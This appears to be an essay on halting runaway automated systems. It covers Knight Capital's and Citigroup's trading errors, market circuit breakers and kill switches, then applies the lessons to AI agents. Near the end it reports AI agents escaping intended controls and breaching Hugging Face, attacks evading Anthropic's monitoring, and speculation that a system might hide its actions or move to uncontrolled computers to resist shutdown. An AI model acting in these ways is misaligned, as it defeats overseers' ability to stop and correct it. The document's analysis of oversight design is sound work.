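The servers ran a router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had never deleted. Power Peg sent out small orders until a counter indicated that the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. Without the counter, Power Peg would keep sending orders indefinitely if anyone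 switched it on.

In 2012 Knight wrote new code for the router so that its customers could take part in a New York Stock Exchange program due to start on 1 August. The new code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. Reusing it would have been safe if Knight had removed Power Peg from every server, as it intended. Staff installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed the eighth server. Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check.

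The first warning came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, almost an hour and a half before the market opened. Some customers' orders for early trading caused an internal system to email a group of staff about an error it described as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the opening, and nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff did not usually read such messages when they arrived. The wording can't have helped, because "disabled" suggests that an old and dangerous function was safely turned off.

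When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending orders without stopping. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but did not pass this on to the router. Senior staff noticed something odd almost at once, because a large volume of positions was building up in an account that held trades the system could not match to a customer's order.

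That account had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it did not stop the router. The screen staff used to monitor risk did not show the limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account also mixed trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where these trades came from.

Knight's technology team tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. Apparently suspecting the new code, they removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly. The old code on those servers still contained Power Peg, so incoming orders now activated it on all eight servers instead of one.

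Knight stopped the orders after about 45 minutes. According to the SEC's announcement of the settlement, the router had by then sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 from customers. The figure in the settlement itself is 4 million completed trades, so the number of orders may have been higher. Knight had built up unwanted holdings of about $3.5 billion in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others.

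A loss of $460 million over 45 minutes is about $10.2 million a minute, or $170,000 a second. This is only an average, since the attempted repair probably made the later minutes more expensive, and Knight still had to dispose of the unwanted positions after the orders stopped. Its long and short positions together reached $6.65 billion, growing by an average of about $148 million a minute. At that rate, they would pass a $2 million limit in less than a second, too quickly for even someone who knew the limit and watched the screen constantly to enforce it.

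Knight's mistaken trades also affected other investors. Knight traded shares of 154 companies by mistake, and for 37 of them the share price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume. Some investors got a worse price than they otherwise would have, and others got a better one.

Knight could also have learned from a smaller accident. In October 2011, after a weekend test, one of its trading desks kept using the test data when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed the system responsible and added an item to a checklist but, according to the SEC, did not consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. Its compliance reviews mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, so they were also unlikely to reveal missing ones.

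### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Ten years later, Citigroup had many of the controls that Knight had lacked, and they stopped most of a much larger error. The following figures come from the *Final Notices* (2024) in which two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), fined the bank's London trading company a total of almost £62 million.

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million to hedge a deal with a client. The tool that traders sometimes used to build such baskets was unavailable, so at 8:54 the trader entered the order directly. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for the basket's value. One unit was worth more than $7,600, so the order came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks.

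The trader then checked the size of the basket in a field that relied on an outside data feed. The feed was down, so the system replaced the missing price with minus one, multiplied it by 58 million units and displayed −58,000,000. This looked like the $58 million sale the trader expected, but other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

At 8:56 a box appeared with 711 warnings. Sixty-five reported hard limits, which block an order whatever the trader does. The other 646 were soft warnings, all of which the trader could dismiss without scrolling down, even though the box showed only 18 lines at a time. One warning should have given the total value of the basket, but because of the missing data it stated only that the system could not find that value.

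Reading all 711 lines at three seconds each would have taken more than half an hour. Reading a few should have been enough to show that something was wrong, but the trader dismissed them without reading the whole list. The trader then clicked "OK" on a last confirmation box that gave the total value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times what the trader had intended.

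By then, the hard limits had removed more than half of the basket by value. The rest went to CitiSmart, the bank's automated trading system, which was supposed to sell it gradually over the day.

| What happened to the basket | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---:|---:|
| Trader entered it by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard limits blocked part of it | 58 | $248 billion |
| CitiSmart refused part of it at the start | 7 | $7 billion |
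| CitiSmart suspended part of it during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| No control suspended these orders | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| CitiSmart sold shares before the trader cancelled | 283, most only in part | $1.4 billion |

The two hard limits applied to each order separately, blocking any order above $2 billion or 200 million shares. Hundreds of orders in the basket could therefore each stay under the limits while adding up to $196 billion. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used a hard limit on whole baskets since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the error. The same limit in London would have cancelled the entire basket.

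Another control suspended trading in a stock if its price had moved too far since the order arrived. Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and had not reviewed it since. The control suspended only eight orders. People can easily leave a limit loose after an emergency, because nothing goes wrong on the day they should have tightened it.

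The gradual selling schedule may have done more to limit the damage than any of the warnings. CitiSmart began selling at 8:56:40 and had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it had accepted when the trader cancelled the order almost 14 minutes later. The schedule was meant to get a good price, but it also slowed the selling. Even so, an index of European shares outside Britain fell by just over 4% within five minutes.

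Two teams were supposed to notice the order. The desk that normally watched these orders was short-staffed because of planned leave and had handed the job to another desk at 8:48. The second desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders within six seconds of the start of trading. Its staff did not escalate the alerts. They called other trading desks and read the newswires to find out why the market was falling, and at first did not connect the fall with an order from their own bank.

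The second team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

The trader eventually found the mistake. At 9:07 they checked a separate risk system, expecting the desk to gain from rising share prices. It showed a large and growing position in the opposite direction, concentrated in Europe. The trader went back to the order, saw what had happened and, after several attempts, cancelled it at 9:10:30. Citigroup lost $48 million, or about $3.5 million for each minute of selling.

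Before the error, the PRA had repeatedly told Citigroup that its trading controls were poor, and the firm's own auditors had found weaknesses in them. In a smaller incident in 2018, which cost $2.7 million, staff had missed an important alert in a monitoring tool that did not rank alerts by size or urgency. Before May 2022, Citigroup had fixed many of the problems its reviewers identified, but those fixes did not include a hard limit on London baskets.

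### Which step was too slow?

The table gives local times for each case.

| | Flash Crash | Knight Capital | Citigroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault begins | 2:32 p.m., if the fund's sale was the trigger | 9:30 a.m. | 8:56:40 a.m., after a typing error at 8:54 |
| First warning | Falling prices, with no alarm that identified a cause | 8:01 a.m., by email | 8:56 a.m., in a pop-up box |
| Someone notices | Within minutes | About 9:30 a.m. | 9:07 a.m. |
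| Someone understands | Months later, and still in dispute | The SEC gives no time | Between 9:07 and 9:10:30 a.m. |
| It stops | 2:45:28 p.m. for E-minis, about 3 p.m. for most shares | About 10:15 a.m. | 9:10:30 a.m. |

At Citigroup, detection took the longest. The trader discovered that something was wrong more than ten minutes after the first sale, and understanding the error and cancelling the order took another three and a half minutes. If the covering desk had called the trader at 8:57, the selling might have stopped by about 9:01. That would have saved Citigroup much of its loss but helped other investors less, because most of the fall in share prices had happened by then. Protecting them required stopping the order before it reached the market.

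There was time to do that. The trader could have looked at the warning box for as long as they liked, and Knight's staff had 89 minutes between the first email and the opening of the market. Their problem at that stage was a lack of usable evidence. The information was there, but in 97 emails that looked like routine messages and a list of 711 warnings that showed 18 at a time. (In Citigroup's case the final confirmation was perfectly clear, so the trader's own carelessness has to take some of the blame.)

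People at Knight noticed the problem almost immediately after the market opened but did not understand it. They had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so they kept looking for the cause. Disconnecting the router would have disrupted customers who relied on it, and it normally handled at least 1% of American share trading. But at the average rate of loss, stopping it after five minutes would have limited the losses to around $50 million.

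We can't estimate from cases like these how often human supervision fails, because regulators rarely publish detailed accounts of faults that somebody caught in time. But the cases do suggest that it is risky to require people to understand a problem before trading can be stopped. In the Flash Crash, no one could see the whole problem. The fund knew about its own order, each trading firm knew its own positions, and CME could see the E-mini market but not what every stock exchange was doing. CME's computers could still stop the fall in E-minis because their rule required only a measurement of how far the price was about to move. Knight's engineers looked for an explanation first, while the firm lost about $10 million a minute.

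## Do circuit breakers buy time for judgement?

American stock exchanges also had a circuit breaker during the Flash Crash of 2010 but, unlike CME's five-second pause in E-minis, it was not triggered. It was designed to halt trading in all shares if the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 10% from the previous day's close. The Dow fell about 9%. Even a 10% fall would not have triggered the halt, because the 10% threshold stopped applying at 2:30 p.m., two minutes before the fund began its sale.

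American exchanges introduced the first circuit breakers in 1988, a year after the Dow fell 22.6% in one day. IEX's *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers part 1* quotes their official purpose, which included an "enhanced opportunity to assess information". The exchanges have rewritten the rules several times since, usually after a halt that came too early or a crash that didn't trigger one. This history comes from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a study by American exchanges, the brokerage industry's regulator and advisers from large trading and investment firms.

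### How the American rules work

Regulators approved the current version in 2012. It uses the S&P 500 instead of the Dow and measures falls from the previous day's close. A fall of 7% or 13% halts trading in all American shares for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the rest of the day. Each 15-minute halt can happen only once a day, and neither can happen after 3:25 p.m., because the market closes at 4.

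The central system that distributes share prices receives a new value of the index every second. When the index crosses a set level, the system sends a message and the exchanges stop trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds.

Individual shares also have price limits, under a scheme called limit up-limit down (LULD). According to the LULD Operating Committee, which runs the scheme, shares in most large companies may not trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. For smaller companies the limit is 10%. The limits are wider for shares that cost $3 or less, and for large companies' shares in the last 25 minutes of the trading day.

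Suppose a large company's shares have averaged $25, so the lower limit is $23.75 and nobody can sell for less. Bad news drives buyers away until the cheapest shares on offer cost exactly $23.75. If buyers take all the shares offered at that price within 15 seconds, or the sellers cancel, trading continues. Otherwise the company's main exchange stops trading in the share for five minutes, and can extend the pause by another five.

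A slower decline may never reach the limit, because the limit moves with the average. Once the average has fallen to $24, the lower limit is $22.80. The limits on single shares therefore depend on how fast prices are falling, while the market-wide rule depends on how far they have fallen since the previous day.

### What people do during a halt

According to *Critical Market Crashes*, the traditional argument for a halt is that it lets brokers contact clients, get new instructions and collect margin, the money investors must put up to cover possible losses. Traders can also cancel orders they no longer want and enter new ones.

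Trading then restarts with an auction in each share. The exchange collects orders and looks for a single price that satisfies everyone who offered better terms than that price, instead of matching orders one by one as they arrive. According to NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024), the trading firm responsible for each share on the New York Stock Exchange can run this auction by computer, or by hand if conditions call for it. An auction run by hand may finish later than the 15-minute mark.

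Fifteen minutes is long enough to understand a mistake like Citigroup's, but not one like Knight's or the causes of the Flash Crash. However, investors can decide what price they would accept without knowing why the market fell. A halt gives them time for that narrower decision, and the auction combines thousands of such decisions into a price.

### Halts that hid prices, 24 August 2015

On the morning of 24 August 2015, American shares opened sharply lower after a worldwide sell-off. The worst disorder was in exchange-traded funds, which own baskets of shares and trade like shares themselves. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. To do this, they need to know what the basket is worth.

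Circuit breakers often failed to buy time for judgement on the morning of August 24, 2015. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that safeguards against a crash had kept nearly half of the shares held by exchange-traded funds from starting to trade when the New York Stock Exchange opened. The funds' prices plunged, which triggered the limits on single securities. There were 1,278 halts, 1,058 of them in just 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each. The SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, said that some of these products had traded far below the value of their holdings, according to Markets Media's *August volatility draws SEC scrutiny on ETFs*.

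The safeguards interfered with each other. When trading in a share is delayed, traders lose information they need to value a fund that holds it, and a halt in the fund then stops them from buying the fund when it is underpriced. The halts don't fully explain the price swings. A fund that follows the Nasdaq 100 index also swung wildly, although every share listed on Nasdaq opened on time, and 80% of exchange-traded products had no halts.

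### Levels set too close together

The American market-wide breaker first halted trading on 27 October 1997. The exchanges then set its levels in Dow points instead of percentages, and the levels had not kept up with rising share prices. The first level was 250 points in 1988, or about 12% of the Dow. By October 1997 it was 350 points, which was only 4.5%.

The Dow reached this level at 2:36 p.m. and trading stopped for half an hour. When the market reopened, the Dow fell another 200 points in 24 minutes, which closed the market for the day. SEC staff later noted that the Dow had fallen as far as the first level on 11 earlier days since 1945, and they saw little sign that buyers had been running out. People may have rushed to sell before the market closed because the second level was so near the first.

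In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading after the market fell 5% and closed it after a fall of 7% (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017, *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*). The market reached both levels on 4 and 7 January, two of the rule's first four trading days, and the authorities quickly abolished it. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to news.

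Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, told Vereckey in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that the limits were too tight for China, where share prices normally move more than in the United States. A tight limit in a volatile market will stop trading on days when nothing has gone wrong, even though the wish for calm makes such a limit tempting there.

### Four halts in March 2020

The American breaker did not halt trading again until the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, when it did so four times in ten days. The table shows how far the S&P 500 fell from the previous day's close. All four halts came at the 7% level.

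| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The mechanics of the halts worked. The exchanges promptly stopped trading in all shares, and every company in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Prices fell further after all four halts, but that does not count against them, because the news was very bad and a circuit breaker is meant to keep a market orderly, not to keep prices up.

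The MWCB Working Group, which included the exchanges that run the system, concluded that the halts seemed to calm the market without doing harm. Its main evidence was that prices fluctuated less from second to second after the reopening auctions. But the first minutes of the day are often the most volatile, and three of the four halts began within six minutes of the opening, so some of that calm would probably have come without the halts.

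*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* gives a more mixed picture of the same halts. Immediately after the market reopened, prices were more volatile and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider. But trading also increased, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. This buying is better evidence for halts, because a lack of buyers made the Flash Crash so severe. However, Chen saw no obvious signs that the market was malfunctioning as it approached the 7% level, and thinks it would probably have been fine without the halts.

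These studies measured prices and orders, so they can show that buyers came back but not whether anyone spent the 15 minutes thinking.

### Ten halts in Korea

South Korea has the most recent experience with circuit breakers. Its rule halts trading for 20 minutes if the main share index, the KOSPI, stays more than 8% down for over a minute, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). A ten-minute auction follows. A fall of 15% has the same effect, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day.

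On 6 November 2026, the Korea Exchange halted trading at 9:03 a.m., three minutes after the market opened. The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) reports that it was the exchange's tenth circuit breaker of the year. Shortly after trading resumed, the exchange also used a sidecar, a milder measure that suspends only program trading, in which computers place the orders. The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) describes another sidecar on 23 November, which lasted five minutes and took effect after index futures had been down at least 5% for at least a minute.

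By July 2026, more than half of all the market-wide halts in the KOSPI's history had occurred that year, according to Edaily's *올해만 서킷브레이커 '7번'…잦은 발동에 기술적 반등도 힘 잃었나* (2026). In earlier years the market had often rebounded strongly the day after a halt, but this had become less reliable. On 23 June, trading halted at 2:33 p.m. (Edaily, *코스피, 사이드카 이어 서킷브레이커까지…8% 급락에 거래 일시중단*, 2026), and the KOSPI closed down 9.99% at 8,203.84. Five months later it stood at about 4,211, about half that level.

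Circuit breakers could not have prevented a decline that lasted months, and should not have. The number of halts is more worrying. If the KOSPI falls 8% in a day every few weeks, an 8% fall no longer identifies an emergency, and each halt also prevents investors from selling for ordinary reasons.

### Do traders rush to beat the halt?

Many traders suspect that a circuit breaker can help cause the fall that sets it off. When the market nears the trigger level, people who fear a halt sell while they still can, which pushes prices down to it. Economists call this the magnet effect.

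*Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) showed how the prospect of a halt could speed up selling even if everyone behaves sensibly. Suppose ten funds each need to sell 50,000 shares by the end of the day and plan to sell 10,000 an hour to avoid pushing down the price. With the market down 6.5%, they realise a halt might prevent them from finishing, so they sell everything at once. Buyers who expected 100,000 shares in the next hour now face 500,000. The funds would all have got better prices if they had all waited, but none could count on the others to do so.

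*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) describes a second mechanism, based on the risk of owning shares during a halt. Someone who holds a share when trading stops cannot sell it, whatever news arrives. This makes shares less attractive as the market nears the trigger, so the price has to fall further before anyone is willing to hold them.

Their mathematical model compares the same market with and without a circuit breaker. With one, prices swing more as they approach the trigger, sharp falls become more likely than sharp rises, and trading surges. The probability of a halt then rises faster and faster. The researchers found the same patterns in E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020. However, the bad news that brings a market near its trigger also makes prices swing and people trade, so the data would look much the same in a crash without a magnet effect.

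Other studies disagree about the magnet effect. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) lists 33 empirical studies, of which 21 found the effect and 12 did not. Most looked at price limits on single shares or futures, not market-wide halts, and few could estimate what would have happened without the limit. The effect shows up more often in shares than in futures, where a couple of studies found that prices moved slightly away from the limit.

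Evidence on market-wide halts is thinner. Goldstein and Kavajecz studied the American market in October 1997 and found that many investors cancelled buy orders in the nine minutes before the Dow approached its trigger. Hao found no magnet effect from China's halts. But *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined a few Chinese shares that were rising towards their own daily price ceilings while the market collapsed. By one measure, the pull of those ceilings grew sixfold when the index came within 3% of a market-wide halt.

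The March 2020 halts provide some evidence against a magnet effect. Researchers at WFE, the trade body for stock exchanges, found that traders tended to avoid aggressive trading just before the halts. The MWCB Working Group also saw no sign of the effect. It noted that the S&P 500 fell 6.07% on 11 March without reaching the 7% threshold for a halt, and 12.18% on 16 March without reaching the 13% threshold for a second halt.

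Two near misses are weak evidence, and these halts were also a poor test. On 16 March the market reached its trigger one second after opening, which left traders no time to rush. The market approached its trigger gradually only on 18 March, over about two hours.

The magnet effect is probably real, but likely to be weak when the trigger is far beyond an ordinary bad day and strong when a second, more drastic trigger lies just behind the first, as in China. Subrahmanyam later suggested giving regulators some discretion over when to halt trading, because traders cannot rush to trade before a halt they cannot predict. That would weaken the magnet effect but bring back the problem automatic halts were designed to solve, since somebody would have to decide while prices fell.

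### Why a halt must cover every market

In 2010 the New York Stock Exchange could slow trading in a share whose price was moving too fast, to give more buyers time to arrive. Other exchanges did not have to slow down too. Suppose New York has buyers for 5,000 shares at around $40, while a smaller exchange has a buyer for 300 shares at $39 and, below that, only a stub quote of one cent. While New York is trading normally, a seller can sell 1,000 shares there for about $40 each. If New York slows down and the seller's computer sends the order to the smaller exchange, the first 300 shares sell for $39 each and the other 700 for one cent each.

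Something like this may have happened to Accenture in the Flash Crash. Regulators have since banned stub quotes, and a five-minute halt in trading a share now applies on every exchange.

The measurement that triggers a halt also needs wide coverage. A British government review, *Stock market circuit breakers*, warns that if the trigger depends on prices in one market, investors will move to substitutes and volatility will move with them. In Subrahmanyam's model, this happens even when the halt applies to both a main market and a smaller one. Traders move to the smaller market before the halt, so the main market becomes less liquid and the smaller one more volatile.

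American circuit breakers still had gaps in coverage in 2020. CME's computers did not receive the message that stopped the stock exchanges, so its staff listened for the announcement on a conference call and halted E-minis by hand. This took about a minute each time, and about 4,400 futures and options contracts changed hands in the meantime. A separate CME rule stopped E-minis from falling more than 5% overnight. E-minis reached this limit before three of the four halts, so investors could not see whether futures traders expected a fall of 7% when the stock market opened. CME later changed the overnight limit to 7%.

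### What a good breaker needs

Besides wide coverage, a circuit breaker needs a signal that is fast and that people trust. The Working Group considered replacing the S&P 500 with the price of a single fund or future, but decided that one product can jump for reasons unrelated to the market. In December 2020 a burst of orders moved the largest S&P 500 fund from about $365 to $378 and most of the way back in less than a second. The index is much harder to disturb because it averages 500 companies. Korea filters out brief moves by requiring the fall to last a minute, which is a long delay in a crash.

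Even the S&P 500 had what the Working Group called a single point of failure, because one company calculated it with no fully independent backup. Chen would prefer regulators to look beyond prices for more direct evidence that trading has become disorderly. That would prevent some unnecessary halts, but people are more likely to dispute a judgement about disorder than a percentage. Either would help AI developers, who have no measurement as quick and widely accepted as a share index.

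The halt also needs a set length, so that investors know when they can trade again. In 1988 the American halts lasted one or two hours. The exchanges shortened them in 1996, arguing that better technology let them deal with a surge of orders sooner. A longer halt allows more time for thought, but if Chen and colleagues are right, it also makes shares riskier to hold and gives people more reason to sell beforehand.

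Finally, a circuit breaker needs a rule for restarting trading. On some exchanges, if an auction would produce a price outside a set range, the computer widens the range and tries again five minutes later. In March 2020, exchange-traded products covered by this rule were less likely than others to halt again within half an hour of reopening. The two groups of products may have differed in other ways, but the result is consistent with the rule's purpose of giving buyers more time when the first auction attracts too few. CME now restarts E-mini futures five minutes before shares, so that investors have a recent price to guide them.

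Firms need practice even when the restart rule is clear. They told the Working Group that differences between the exchanges' procedures had confused them at first, and shares reopened fastest after the fourth halt. The group recommended that important trading firms join a test at least once a year, so that they would not have to learn the procedure during a crash.

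## What can a kill switch stop, and who should control it?

A circuit breaker stops everyone for a set time, whereas a kill switch usually stops only one firm or program and has no time limit. A kill switch suits a fault like Knight's, where the rest of the market was working normally and a five-minute pause would not have fixed the problem. American and European regulators now require trading firms to have limits that block orders automatically, and European rules also require a kill switch.

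### Limits that block orders

In the United States, the SEC's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010) introduced the Market Access Rule six months after the Flash Crash. The rule applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange, including those that let customers send orders through their connection.

Under the SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5*, a broker must set credit or capital limits in advance, for each customer and for itself, and reject any order that would exceed them. It must also reject orders that look like duplicates or whose price or size looks wrong. Suppose a customer has used $9.6 million of a $10 million limit. The broker's computer accepts an order for $300,000 but rejects one for $500,000, without anyone having to work out whether the customer made a mistake.

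The limits must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer cannot raise its own. A broker may delegate certain legal checks to a customer that is also a registered broker and is better placed to do them, but it may not delegate the financial limits. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

The rule already applied to Knight in 2012, but Knight's $2 million limit could not block an order.

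### The European kill switch

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on any or all exchanges. A firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Otherwise, it could not stop one faulty algorithm without stopping them all.

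ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, explains in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a firm's kill switch may consist of several switches and procedures, as long as a single decision can immediately withdraw all its orders or any subset of them. Compliance staff must either have access to the kill switch or always be able to reach someone who does. The firm must also test its controls every year with twice the heaviest message traffic of the previous six months, which is sensible because a runaway program may itself overload the system.

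The same regulation also requires an automatic kill switch. Firms must count how many times an algorithm repeats a strategy, and the system must shut down when the count reaches a preset limit. It stays off until a designated staff member turns it back on. Knight's router sent almost 19,000 orders for each one it was trying to fill, so even a high limit would have stopped it early.

Exchanges have a kill switch too, and it may be the only one that works for a firm whose own computers have failed. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), an exchange can cancel a member's unexecuted orders at the member's request if a technical problem prevents the member from cancelling them itself. The exchange can also cancel orders when it finds erroneous duplicates, or after it or a regulator has suspended trading.

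### What happens after someone presses it

Suppose a firm owns $50 million of shares and is selling index futures as a hedge. It has sold $30 million of futures when another of its programs starts sending absurd orders, and a risk manager cancels everything.

Cancelling the orders removes the absurd ones, but it also removes the order to sell the remaining $20 million of futures. The manager must also block new orders, because a program that is still running may send the cancelled ones again. Completed trades stand, so the firm still owns $50 million of shares with only $30 million of protection. If the market falls 3% before staff can finish the hedge by hand, the firm loses $600,000 on the unprotected $20 million.

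European firms therefore need a policy on when to use the switch and another way to manage the orders and positions that remain afterwards. They must also be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market. ESMA suggests "adequate and gradual procedures" for this, which are hard to reconcile with the demand for immediate cancellation. One way to do both is to stop only the faulty program and leave the hedges running, but this requires staff to know which program is at fault, and Knight's staff did not know.

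A sudden stop can also hurt other investors. The SEC promoted kill switches for trading platforms after Knight's failure, but *Kill switches may lead to systemic risk, expert warns* reports that industry experts thought they might backfire. When a firm that supplies many of a market's buy orders stops, those orders vanish. A market can usually cope with losing one such firm, but it copes much less well if the same fall in prices makes many firms stop at once, as happened in the Flash Crash when trading firms' automatic pauses took away buyers. The objection is therefore stronger against switches that respond to market prices than against those that respond to a firm's own errors, which other firms are unlikely to make at the same moment.

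### Should a person or a machine press it?

Staff have reason to hesitate before using a kill switch. Suppose stopping trading costs a firm $200,000 in lost business, failing to stop during a real fault costs $5 million, and one alarm in ten is real. Over ten alarms, stopping every time costs $2 million and never stopping costs $5 million, so the firm should stop every time. But nine times out of ten, the person who stopped trading will have cost the firm $200,000 for nothing, and her manager may hold that against her when setting her bonus.

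European rules partly address this problem by requiring someone from an independent risk team, who must not report to the trader, to watch the algorithms in real time alongside the trader. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event, but staff are then only required to act "as soon as possible". At Knight's average rate of loss, a five-second delay would cost less than $1 million, but each minute staff took to act would cost about $10 million.

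Bonuses don't influence an automatic trigger, but it can act only on what somebody chose to measure, and it may go off on a busy day when nothing is wrong. People are better at noticing problems that nobody foresaw, as when the Citigroup trader realised that a position was growing in the wrong direction.

When a false alarm does much less harm than a missed fault, it makes sense to let the machine stop the activity and have a person decide when to restart it. The person can then exercise judgement after losses have stopped growing, or at least slowed. But the restart must not be too easy. Under the European rules, a firm may send an order its controls have blocked only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, and only after risk staff verify it and a designated person authorises it. Citigroup's trader, by contrast, could dismiss hundreds of soft warnings without anyone else's approval.

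### What a stop does not undo

Exchanges can partly undo harm that happens before anyone presses the switch. They can cancel "clearly erroneous" trades, whose prices are so far from the market that somebody must have made a mistake. American exchanges used this power after the Flash Crash. European exchanges can also cancel or revoke trades when their own trading systems or volatility controls malfunction.

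Exchanges can cancel trades because they have a record of every trade, their members have agreed to follow their rules, and there is a delay before delivery. In 2010, American investors exchanged shares and money three business days after a trade, so an exchange could cancel it before anyone had delivered anything. But cancellation covers only some mistakes, and it did not spare Knight or Citigroup their losses.

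Most AI agents work without anything comparable. If an agent emails a customer list to a stranger, no exchange can declare the email void. Software companies can use rollback, which restores a system to an earlier saved state. This works well for code and databases that the company controls, provided somebody kept a copy that the agent could not delete. Rollback can recover a customer list that the agent erased, but if the agent published the list, it can't remove the copies other people have made.

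The clerk at the online shop has the same difficulty. She can restore yesterday's prices in a minute, but she can't get back the goods the shop has already shipped. One answer is to copy the market's delay before delivery, for example by holding an agent's emails and payments for ten minutes so that a stop can still cancel them. That makes the agent slower, and it helps only if someone notices the problem within those ten minutes.

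### Trading agents and the Bank of England

AI agents that trade would at least be subject to the market's existing controls. In the June 2026 speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, considered whether those controls would be enough. Trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but Breeden warned that this could change quickly. Many agents responding to the same event in the same way could make an already stressed market more volatile.

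A kill switch at each firm might not prevent a market-wide sell-off. Suppose ten firms each limit their agent to $1 billion of sales. All ten agents read the same headline, and each sells $200 million of shares. Together they sell $2 billion, but each agent is far below its limit, so no firm has a reason to press its switch. Breeden therefore asks whether authorities can observe and contain the behaviour of the whole system, as well as whether each firm uses its models well.

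The Bank is working on simulations with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to learn which features of an agent's design might cause herding. Breeden suggests that the work could also explore whether markets need something like circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown". A market-wide switch for AI agents would raise the liquidity problem again, because some of the agents it stopped might be the remaining buyers.

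Breeden said that relying on a human in the loop for all the actions of agents that trade or shop for people "is unlikely to be realistic", and that more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability may be needed. She seems right about human approval when agents make thousands of small purchases, but her argument is weaker against asking a person to approve the few large ones.

### Building switches for AI

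AI companies have started to build their own stopping controls. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes how OpenAI changed its procedures after its agents escaped their intended controls and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An AI monitor now reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff if an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

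This is a good rule for people who might hesitate, because they have to justify continuing rather than stopping. Whether 30 minutes is short enough depends on the fault. A 30-minute delay would have cost Knight about $300 million. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, which would have left plenty of time. But it made that judgement about an incident it had already studied, and the next one may look different. OpenAI's stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

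Automatic shutdown needs a reliable detector. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. According to Axios, half of the attacks evaded the monitoring all ten times, and it caught only eight every time.

MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch. An operator can stop a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company's account. The product blocks the credentials the agent needs to reach other systems. Like the Market Access Rule, it places the control at the gateway and does not depend on the agent's cooperation. It can't block an agent from a system the gateway doesn't cover.

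A capable system might resist being stopped, for instance by hiding what it is doing or moving to computers its operator does not control. Some proposals therefore put the control in the hardware. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that would run only with a valid licence, so that withdrawing the licence would cut off an AI system's computing power. Axios notes that versions of the technology exist but would need to be much harder to circumvent.

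### The AI Security Institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had to stop its own agents in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 test runs in which agents using seven different models tried to solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. To measure what the models could do, AISI gave the agents internet access and turned off the developers' misuse filters.

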